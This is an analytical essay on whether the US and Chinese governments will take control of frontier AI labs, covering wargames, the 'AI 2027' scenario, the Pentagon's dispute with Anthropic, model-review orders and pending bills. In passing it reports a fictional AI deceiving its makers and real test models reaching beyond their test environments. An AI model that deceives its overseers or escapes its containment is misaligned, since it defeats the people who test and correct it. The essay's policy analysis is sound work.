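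In discussing command, Gibbons compares how much responsibility can fall on one person. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model. Any harm from the model comes later and through other people, such as someone who uses it to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. It is less apt for what release involves, because an AI model can be published for millions of people to use and improve, unlike a nuclear weapon.

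Presidential control of the nuclear arsenal leaves the final decision to one person, which complicates Aschenbrenner's argument that an executive should no more control superintelligence than Elon Musk should command the arsenal. A president answers to voters and Congress in ways that an executive doesn't, but members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Moving control of superintelligence to the White House would therefore only partly address concerns about concentrated authority.

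Chessen and Martell have a different objection to the Manhattan Project as a model. They argue that such a project might lose the race. A vast secret programme would depend on chips, data centres and power stations, and China is very good at building on that scale. When they wrote in April 2025, China was planning 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. They also doubt that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that decides a contest just by existing. They expect the advantage to go to the country that uses AI most widely, in its economy as well as its armed forces.

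They also worry about public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons and its invisible dangers turned the public against it and slowed its spread. They expect secret military work on AGI to do the same to AI. The parallel is plausible, though nuclear power also became very expensive to build, and a better reputation would have prevented only some of that expense.

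The proposed alternative to a Manhattan Project would teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, on the model of the offices that advise American farmers. It would also fund safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect, collect data, build power stations and try to calm relations with China. Much of this is sensible, but it isn't much like Apollo. Apollo had a single goal that anyone could check and a deadline at the end of the decade, whereas spreading AI through society has no clear point of completion. Kennedy also set his goal because the country was losing a race.

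Most of their programme could also go ahead while private labs kept building the leading models, so it would fall short of the fifth rung. Someone could adopt every item in it and still expect companies to stay in charge.

In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes another model. The government would define what it wanted, set tests, pay for a few ambitious projects, coordinate compute and help the labs keep out spies. This model suits AI better than the Manhattan Project does, because the companies already have the expertise. But Laye is wrong to say he is certain that such an effort would, within a year, produce an AI able to make ten years of AI progress in one year. Nobody has a design for such an AI, whereas companies had already designed their vaccines when Warp Speed began, and scientists knew how to test whether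 a vaccine worked.

### What players do in a simulated race

Since history offers few close parallels, some researchers have had people act out the race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. Each turn covers about two years, and in it teams divide up their research effort and choose up to two policy actions, some of them in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The game builds towards AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

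Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training for such work, and such professionals made up more than half of the group in at least 10 games. Players came mainly from Europe and North America, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

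In most games, states raced through their companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. States competed directly in "a large minority of games", and this often required nationalisation. The study gives no exact number, and it counts public-private partnerships as nationalisation. In the American partnerships, the companies often kept the final say over deploying the most advanced AI, while the armed forces protected them. Many of these partnerships would therefore fall short of the fifth rung.

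Chinese companies worked so closely with their government that the two teams often planned together at one table, and nationalisation was easier and more common in China than in the United States. American governments usually settled for partnerships late in the game. They very rarely used the Defense Production Act, apparently because the companies had by then become rich and influential enough to avoid it.

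Some of that difference comes from the rules. An American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The designers presumably thought this realistic, and they may be right. But because they built this assumption into the rules, the results aren't evidence that nationalisation is harder for the United States.

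The most useful finding is why governments stepped in. Players found it very hard to get rivals to cooperate, and those who succeeded usually used pressure from the top, including nationalisation. This matches the railway case and does not depend on dice rolls. The pattern recurred across games with different players, although the same three facilitators ran all of them.

### How the government draws closer in "AI 2027"

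"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells one story in much more detail. Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI. In the story, a fictional American lab called OpenBrain leads the field, and the US government becomes more closely involved with the lab in stages.

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain shows US officials a model that is extremely good at hacking in early 2027. Somebody suggests nationalising the company. The president's advisers from the technology industry warn that this would ruin a company that produces so much of value, so he only adds security requirements to its contract with the Pentagon. The requirements come too late to stop China from stealing the model. The White House then places military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

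In the autumn, a whistleblower reveals that the company's newest AI may be deceiving its makers. The public is furious, and in response the government puts its own people on a committee that oversees the company. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after the staff protest. The story then has two endings. In one, the committee continues development at speed, while in the other it slows down and the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power.

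The government doesn't buy the company in either ending, but by late 2027 it shares the most important decisions. This is close to the soft nationalisation that others predict, and its causes in the scenario are on the Cairo Review's list of triggers: a dangerous capability, a shock from a rival and a loss of trust in what the lab reports. The protest that saves the chief executive illustrates the argument about talent. None of these steps was due before 2027, so events have not yet tested this part of the scenario.

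### Why neither gives a probability

"A large minority of games" does not support a forecast of, say, 35%. If the state had taken control in exactly 15 of the 43 games, the margin of error would run from about 21% to 49% even if the games were a random sample of possible futures, which they were not. The designers decided how hard each move was and deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be. They included no start-ups as players, so companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had no chance to defend their independence. The game includes American elections, but a dice roll largely settles them, and a player acting as president for an afternoon does not have to deal with donors or a nine-month lawsuit.

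The written record is also thin. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the games, and the findings otherwise rest on the memories of three people who designed the game, ran it and helped write the study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this. They built the game mainly to teach, and it is good for revealing moves that players had not thought of.

"AI 2027" can't supply a probability of a government takeover either, but for a different reason. A detailed story is less likely than any one of its events. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. The chance of a takeover is a different figure, because it includes every way a government could take control, and "AI 2027" covers only two paths. The scenario also drew on exercises of the same general kind as Intelligence Rising, so the two shouldn't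 be counted as independent evidence when they agree.

Asking people for forecasts is a more direct way to get a probability. Laye describes a workshop at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, at which six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts considered what role the US government would play in developing an AI that could make ten years of AI progress in one. They saw the appeal of state leadership and agreed that the labs' defences against spies were poor, but doubted that the government would manage the work directly as it had in the Cold War. Laye concludes that a second Manhattan Project was "not even in the cards".

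These forecasts are more sceptical than the games would suggest, perhaps because the forecasters were thinking about the administration in office, while the games ran until AI was transforming the world. The doubts of eleven people in 2025 are limited evidence, and they predate both the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and the administration's request that AI labs pause work that might break encryption. That request resembles the NSA's approach to the National Science Foundation in 1977, when the agency also had to settle for cooperation.

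## How far has the US government moved towards control?

The US government's powers over AI companies range from requests to seizure. So far it has relied mostly on requests and purchases, and its one serious attempt to punish a lab is still in the courts.

### Requests and coordination

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". ("Super intelligence" is his new official name for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its own models during training and use, a second team inside the company checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board hears from all of them. The companies also promised to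 meet regularly to agree on standards. None of this is legally required, so no official can fine a company that skips a layer.

The accord followed accidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had all disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments. The signatories promised to prevent this, so the stated purpose was safety, but the race helps to explain why the accord requires so little. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

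Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, and this time he did cite the race. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

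Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the Force fits the quiet route to control, in which security officials get close to the labs first. But Trump also told the Force to consult consumers and religious organisations, which a secret weapons programme would not do. The Force has no budget or legal authority of its own, so it can do only what its members' agencies could already do. Those agencies do have some power over companies, since the FTC can sue them under competition and consumer law and the Pentagon chooses which ones to buy from.

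### Contracts

As a customer, a government gets whatever the seller agrees to. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when it wanted more than that.

Anthropic and the military had worked together well. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work, and in July 2025 won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had only the written terms to rely on, because it could neither enforce these limits technically nor see directly how the military used its model.

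In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded draft wording for three months. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop both limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without the limits.

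As the court pointed out, the two threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

At the meeting, Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such objections and would never hold a veto over the department. A government with no foreign rival might want the same freedom from its suppliers, so the episode is better evidence that governments dislike supplier vetoes than that a race makes them take over companies. A race may have made the Pentagon less patient, but that is a guess.

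Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided how much power it gives the government over an AI lab. The act lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. That works well for products the company already sells, such as steel plate or a vaccine. It is less clear whether officials could use the act to make a lab remove a product's conditions of use or train a different model. Dropping two contract terms would have required less of Anthropic than retraining Claude.

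The largest threat to Anthropic came when Trump and Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. These contractors include some of Anthropic's customers, as well as Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power. The $200 million agreement, by contrast, was small for a firm that later raised $81 billion from investors. A government that buys from nearly every large company can therefore do far more damage to a lab by restricting its contractors than by ending its own purchases from the lab.

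The California court struck down these measures in August. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, denied it a hearing and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. The government's entire written case was a four-page memorandum that Michael produced after two of the three measures had been taken. Its lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. While the label was in force, officials were still pursuing a contract with the company and telling it "we are very close here".

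The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal. Huamani reports that the September appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work, unless a rehearing changes that. So the government can shut a lab out of military work, at least for now, but it hasn't shown that it can make one cooperate.

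### Early access to new models

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, according to the Cairo Review. This was a much milder use of the act than Hegseth had in mind. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for government review of AI models. Officials design classified tests of how well a model can hack, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision that the law firm Pillsbury says the director of the NSA makes after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government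 access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners.

Trump's order is weaker in law than Biden's but brings officials closer to the technology, because access to a model lets government testers examine it themselves instead of relying on a company's report of what it found. Counting only legal duties would make the government appear to have retreated from AI since 2023.

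Officials cited the race both as a reason to act and as a reason for restraint. The White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists keeping American leadership in AI among the order's aims. But Trump had pulled an earlier draft amid worries that it would make the United States less competitive, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That draft would have allowed up to 90 days of early access. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the figure in the final order was 30.

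A 90-day wait would have lasted nearly half as long as the seven-month lead that jhallard thought American labs had over China. It would have delayed only the release, since a lab can train its next model while officials examine the last one, but a lab doesn't start to earn its money back until release. In this case, fear of losing the race clearly reduced the government's power over the labs. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says America leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

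It is hard to tell how voluntary the scheme is. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it doesn't stop Congress from creating a licence or officials from using other powers. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later it was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect early access to every advanced model.

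Whether that amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that declines. No leading lab is known to have declined. After February, a chief executive might reasonably fear being the first, even if no official made a threat.

### Holding back a release

The temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 went further, because it overrode Anthropic's judgement that the model was ready. Anthropic said officials gave it no evidence or specifics about the suspected way around the model's safeguards, and that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. The first warning reportedly came from Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that hosts Anthropic's models.

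The Cairo Review couldn't establish who had the authority to decide. Intelligence officials, the Commerce Department, the White House and a cloud company all seem to have been involved, and they apparently improvised the procedure. No federal law gives an official a general power to approve or block AI models. The government still held one back, though only temporarily and with a company that cooperated.

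Officials cited misuse, rather than the race, as their reason for restricting the model. The Cairo Review raises the possibility that they had secret information that Chinese actors had obtained some of the model's abilities, but describes this as unlikely to have been the main motive. The race may even be a reason to avoid such restrictions. A foreign business that sees the US government cut off an American model overnight has more reason to build on Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once it has a copy.

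The essay predicts that disputes like this one will produce formal powers of review. That is plausible, since neither side would want a procedure that depends on informal phone calls. But a confused dispute can also persuade officials to avoid getting involved, and in the first major step afterwards, the September accord, the administration left the checking to companies and their auditors.

### Shares in the companies

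The administration has shown that it is willing to own part of a technology company. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that the government had already awarded. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Officials presented the deal as a way to strengthen American chipmaking, so international rivalry was part of the reason. But Intel was losing money and needed help, which isn't true of the leading AI labs.

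Reports that the government might take stakes in the labs appeared in early June 2026 (e.g. Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Later that month Trump gave a reason for liking the idea that didn't depend on competition with China. He wanted the public to share in the profits and said "it would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

Nor did OpenAI. It had been talking to White House officials for more than a year about donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to a public wealth fund, which would pass on some of the returns from AI to citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that taxpayers would put in nothing. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the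 stock market. Five per cent of both companies would be worth nearly $160 billion, or about $460 for each American.

A stake that small might even weaken the government's will to use its existing powers. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict of interest. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $7 billion. A company might therefore see the donation as cheap protection against regulation, whatever its other motives.

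Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take half of each major AI company is different in kind, because half of the votes would usually give the government control. If the government had to pay, half of Anthropic alone would cost about $875 billion, based on the company's value at the end of its first day of trading.

The government has not yet applied any of this to an AI lab. Talks were reported in June and July, but there is no public sign that they led to an agreement. Anthropic has since sold shares on the open market, where the government could buy some if Congress gave it the money.

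### What would a seizure take?

President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 because he feared that an imminent strike would leave the army in Korea short of weapons. The companies' managers kept their jobs but now worked for the government. A judge ruled against the seizure within three weeks, but the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case eight weeks after Truman's order.

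The court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman's order had no basis in either. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. When Congress has been silent, the president's power depends on the circumstances. Jackson put Truman in the weakest position, because Congress had passed other laws to deal with such disputes and had chosen not to give presidents a general power to seize factories.

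In 1952 the Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but Truman's lawyers called it too cumbersome and slow for the emergency. Congress let that part lapse the following year. The act, which Hegseth threatened to use, can therefore make a company fill the government's orders first, but it can't give the government ownership of the company. An open takeover of an AI lab would almost certainly need a new law. If a president seized a lab without one, the company's lawyers would surely argue that Congress had once granted such a power and then allowed it to expire.

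The Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay for what it took, normally at market value. At the valuations above, Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $3.15 trillion, roughly a tenth of what the US economy produces in a year. Taking over Google's AI laboratory would be harder, because officials would have to separate it from a search engine and a cloud business that depend on the same models. The government can take property first and settle the price later, so it wouldn't need all the money in advance, and valuing the companies wouldn't have to delay a takeover during a race.

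Temporary control, like that of the railways, would be cheaper at first. But in 1951 the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate a coal company for losses during a wartime seizure of its mine. Such losses could be very large for an AI lab. If a third of the researchers left during a year of government control, the owners would get back a company worth much less than before and would ask the government for the difference.

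### Bills before Congress

Congress could supply the missing authority, and several members want to give the government more power over frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and members would have to reintroduce any that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in early January.

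Anthropic circulated a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published in October. At the other extreme, an essay in The Cairo Review quotes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The essay interprets this as early planning for an emergency, not as a policy anyone intends to carry out soon.

| Proposal | What the government could do | An important limit |
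|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require approval before an advanced model's release | Companies still choose what to build |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |
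| Anthropic's draft | Block a model after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The court decides |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Consider nationalisation as one response to superintelligence | Contingency planning, not a seizure |

These bills could make a takeover less likely. The power to inspect a model and stop its release would address many of the government's fears, and evaluators inside the labs would make officials less likely to be surprised by a dangerous development. The United States has licensed nuclear power stations for decades while leaving most of them privately owned.

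Regulation can also make a takeover easier to carry out. Federal regulators had collected the railways' accounts for decades before 1917, and the government used those figures to work out what to pay the owners after it took over. Evaluators who had spent two years inside Anthropic or OpenAI would know which people mattered and where the weights were, so a president who wanted to take charge in a crisis would have a staff ready. But the war caused the railway takeover. The railways had been under federal regulation for 30 years before it, and they returned to regulation afterwards.

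The type of power these bills grant matters more than the amount, and nearly all of it is power to forbid, such as stopping a release or slowing the growth of capabilities. A government that takes over because it fears losing a race wants the labs to pool their chips, work on military systems and move faster, and the power to forbid is of little use for that. So the bills would do more to prepare the government for a takeover prompted by an accident than for one prompted by fear of losing to China. The SAFE AI Act would even let officials slow American labs down, which a government in a close race would find hard to do unless its rival slowed down as well.

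### The cryptography discoveries as a test

The events made public in December 2026 are the closest so far to what Aschenbrenner imagined. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) names no algorithms and withholds the companies' methods. It says that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

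Few discoveries could matter more to a spy agency, whose job is to read other countries' messages and protect its own country's. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the weaknesses were new and real, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The US government had known about them for months. In that time it asked the labs to pause the work, as VandeHei reported, but it didn't seize the models, draft the researchers or move anyone to a secure site.

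Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no connection to the government. No such rule covers mathematics that breaks codes, so the government had less legal power to control it. Officials could have asked Congress for a similar rule, but they would have had to explain to several hundred legislators why they needed it.

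This is strong evidence that a capability of national importance doesn't automatically lead to a government takeover. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a lab won't cooperate, because these two labs did nearly everything a security official could have wanted. They reported the discovery, kept quiet about it for months and still haven't published the methods. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February, over a matter that hadn't affected any mission Anthropic knew of, the government tried to cut it off from much of the economy. If a lab had insisted on publishing the mathematics, the government might have tried to force it not to.

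The discovery also shows why seizing one lab would achieve little. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a government that controlled only one would still have had to deal with the other. If Chinese developers need about half a year to catch up, as Zhipu nearly did with software attacks, they could reach similar results before American companies and agencies have finished replacing the old cryptography. Racing gives officials a reason to speed up that replacement, which they can do without owning a lab. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster.

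### The United States on the ladder

On the ladder of government involvement, which runs from customer to sole owner, the United States has reached some rungs and largely missed others.

| Rung | Position in December 2026 | The reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer | Reached | Military need, and authority over military decisions |
| 2. Regulator | Barely: no federal law on frontier models | The race, as a reason to hold back |
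| 3. Tester before release | Reached, by agreement | Cybersecurity and American leadership |
| 4. Part owner | Of Intel, but not of a leading lab | American chipmaking; for the labs, a share of the profits |
| 5. Director of the work | Not reached | None |
| 6. Sole owner | Not reached | None |

The country is therefore on the third rung, though not very firmly. Companies submit their models by agreement, and a future president could end the arrangement as easily as Trump ended Biden's. The Fable 5 episode suggests that the testers can sometimes stop a release, so they have somewhat more power in practice than in law. The Genesis Mission doesn't move the country higher, because it leaves the labs alone.

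The race helped bring the government this far but also helped keep its powers weak. Officials cited American leadership when they arranged to test new models, and fears about competitiveness preceded the cut in the testing period from 90 days to 30. To reach the fifth rung, the government would have to choose what the labs build and pay for most of it. There is no public sign that it has told the labs to start any line of research, though it has asked them to stop one.

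## How does the Chinese state steer its AI companies?

Private founders and shareholders control most of the leading Chinese AI labs, and the government mostly influences these labs without running them. Advocates of a US government takeover of AI development often assume, by contrast, that the United States is racing against a Chinese state project.

### Who owns the labs?

Alibaba and ByteDance build large models too, alongside Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu.

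DeepSeek's finances are the best documented. Liang Wenfeng launched the company in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). It first took outside money in June 2026, raising just over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the state's national AI fund 1 billion (东方财富网, 2026, *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资，AI赛道再添重磅催化*). Liang led the round partly to keep control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

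More state money went into DeepSeek in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the new investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single vehicle, and that the round valued the company at about $92 billion. State-owned China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the vehicle's money, equivalent to 1.3% of DeepSeek. China Telecom, also state-owned, invested through the vehicle as well. Some of the private funds in the round may manage state money, so the state's true share is uncertain, but the known state investors hold a small minority.

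| Developer | Who controls it | A documented tie to the state |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder | Small stakes held by the national AI fund and state telecom companies |
| Moonshot | Its founders, with Alibaba among the investors | The internet regulator is investigating its handling of data |
| Zhipu | Its founders and other shareholders; it grew out of Tsinghua University | Investment from state-owned funds in several cities |
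| Alibaba | Its management and public shareholders | Some AI staff need approval to travel abroad |
| ByteDance | Its founders and private investors | State bodies own 1% of a subsidiary and appoint one of its directors |

### Rules on models and data

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of swaying opinion have had to assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Companies must also keep their models' answers within political limits. These rules are mandatory, unlike the American testing scheme, but they exempt models that aren't offered to the public, so officials have much less say over research than over release.

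The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the regulator used its data powers to investigate the two companies in September 2026. Anthropic had alleged that they were passing their users' questions to its Claude models without telling the users. Officials visited both companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). The officials feared that the companies had exposed military, police and business data to Anthropic.

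Anthropic competes with both firms, so its allegations should be treated with caution. If they are true, they are evidence against the view that Beijing runs these labs, because a lab under close state command would be unlikely to send police data to an American company.

### Party channels

The Communist Party can influence companies through party branches, which Chinese law requires companies to accommodate, and through personal contact with their founders. President Xi Jinping met Liang, DeepSeek's founder, and other business leaders in February 2025. The meeting shows that the leadership is interested in DeepSeek, but not that it gives the company orders. Private instructions would leave little public trace, so the Party's influence is harder to assess than the state's other tools.

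### State investment funds

China's national AI fund has 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion. In October the industry ministry said that the fund had invested in a batch of projects and that China had more than 6,600 AI companies, according to 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that the fund directly held about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to company records from July.

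A small stake can still bring influence if it comes with special rights, as ByteDance's 1% arrangement does. But the government is spreading its money widely. A ministry plan for 2026 to 2028 uses the national funds to draw private capital into new venture funds for young AI companies, according to 东方财富网's *工信部：引导各类投资基金加强对优质开源项目的支持力度* (2026). The government would have little reason to fund more AI labs if it were preparing to merge them.

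### Compute and procurement

Chinese labs are short of advanced chips, so whoever supplies computing power has influence over them. The Cairo Review reports that the agency supervising the central government's companies is pressing those companies to build more computing capacity. China's latest five-year plan also provides for government purchases of computing services and for a national system to monitor and allocate capacity. That system could help small firms find spare chips, or let officials decide whose work comes first.

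The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese supplier. The company ran into persistent technical problems during training and went back to Nvidia's chips for that stage.

The state can reward labs that build what it wants by buying from them. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen began using 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's models to process official paperwork. But procurement gives officials less influence over a company that publishes its model's weights. An agency can run the model on its own machines without paying the developer, so the developer depends less on the agency's money.

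### Limits on travel

Since early 2026, some leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad. Bloomberg's sources, cited in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), say the authorities extended this requirement in September to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The requirement isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear if it applies to the families of all restricted specialists.

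Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop people deemed to endanger China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country, AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. Officials had become more worried about losing technology after Meta bought Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. Beijing made Meta undo the deal, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

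After a takeover, Chinese researchers might therefore be unable to leave the country, whereas American researchers could. But a travel ban can't make anyone work well, and it may lead ambitious graduates to emigrate before they become important enough to restrict.

### Why Beijing might not want to seize a lab

The Cairo Review's essay calls the Chinese approach "state steering". It argues that Beijing has less need than Washington to seize a lab because it has many other ways to direct one. Seizure could also drive away the best engineers, slow the release of new models and leave managers focused on officials instead of customers. A seized lab might fall behind even with priority access to the state's chips. As evidence, the essay cites Chinese policy documents that promise better pay for talent, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and help for private firms.

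Those documents show what officials say they want, but Beijing has been willing to damage successful industries before. It halted the record share offering of the payments company Ant in 2020 and banned most for-profit school tutoring the next year. The travel limits also suggest that officials will accept losing some talent for the sake of security. The argument therefore helps explain why Beijing hasn't seized a lab, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing never would.

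According to the essay, Beijing would consider harsher measures in five situations:

1. A lab becomes indispensable but resists official guidance.
2. A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
3. War or sanctions threaten China's access to compute, for example in a crisis over Taiwan.
4. An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
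5. The labs come to rely on foreign computing or capital in ways that Beijing can't accept.

The essay describes the fourth situation as perhaps the most important, and that situation depends directly on a rival. Racing therefore also raises the chance that the Chinese state will take over its AI companies, which supports the weak reading. Even then, according to the essay, officials would probably begin with tighter licensing, guaranteed government access to models, control over compute and direct instructions. The alleged transfers to Claude were a mild case of the fifth situation, and the regulator responded with an investigation.

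### Is China's effort already government-led?

Some American analysts think ownership doesn't matter, because no Chinese company could refuse a serious demand from Beijing. American law enforcement and intelligence agencies added to this case on 8 September by accusing six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies said the Chinese government might have known about it. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations.

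The regulator's later investigation fits this suspicion in one respect. It concerns Chinese data that may have reached Anthropic, and *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) notes that the investigation doesn't focus on Alibaba's larger campaign. Beijing may therefore be content for its companies to copy American models as long as they don't leak anything in return. But even if Beijing tolerates the copying, it isn't necessarily organising it.

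China would reach the fifth rung of the ladder only if the state controlled the goals, funding and use of AI, and the evidence suggests that it does not control the goals. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than about a single race to AGI. The industry ministry's programme for the years to 2030 likewise emphasises chips for training AI, technical standards, robots and factories, according to 中国证券报's *工信部：推动人工智能基金汇聚金融“活水* (2026). DeepSeek's Liang, by contrast, has repeatedly told investors that he is pursuing AGI. If the state were setting DeepSeek's goals, they would probably look more like the ministry's.

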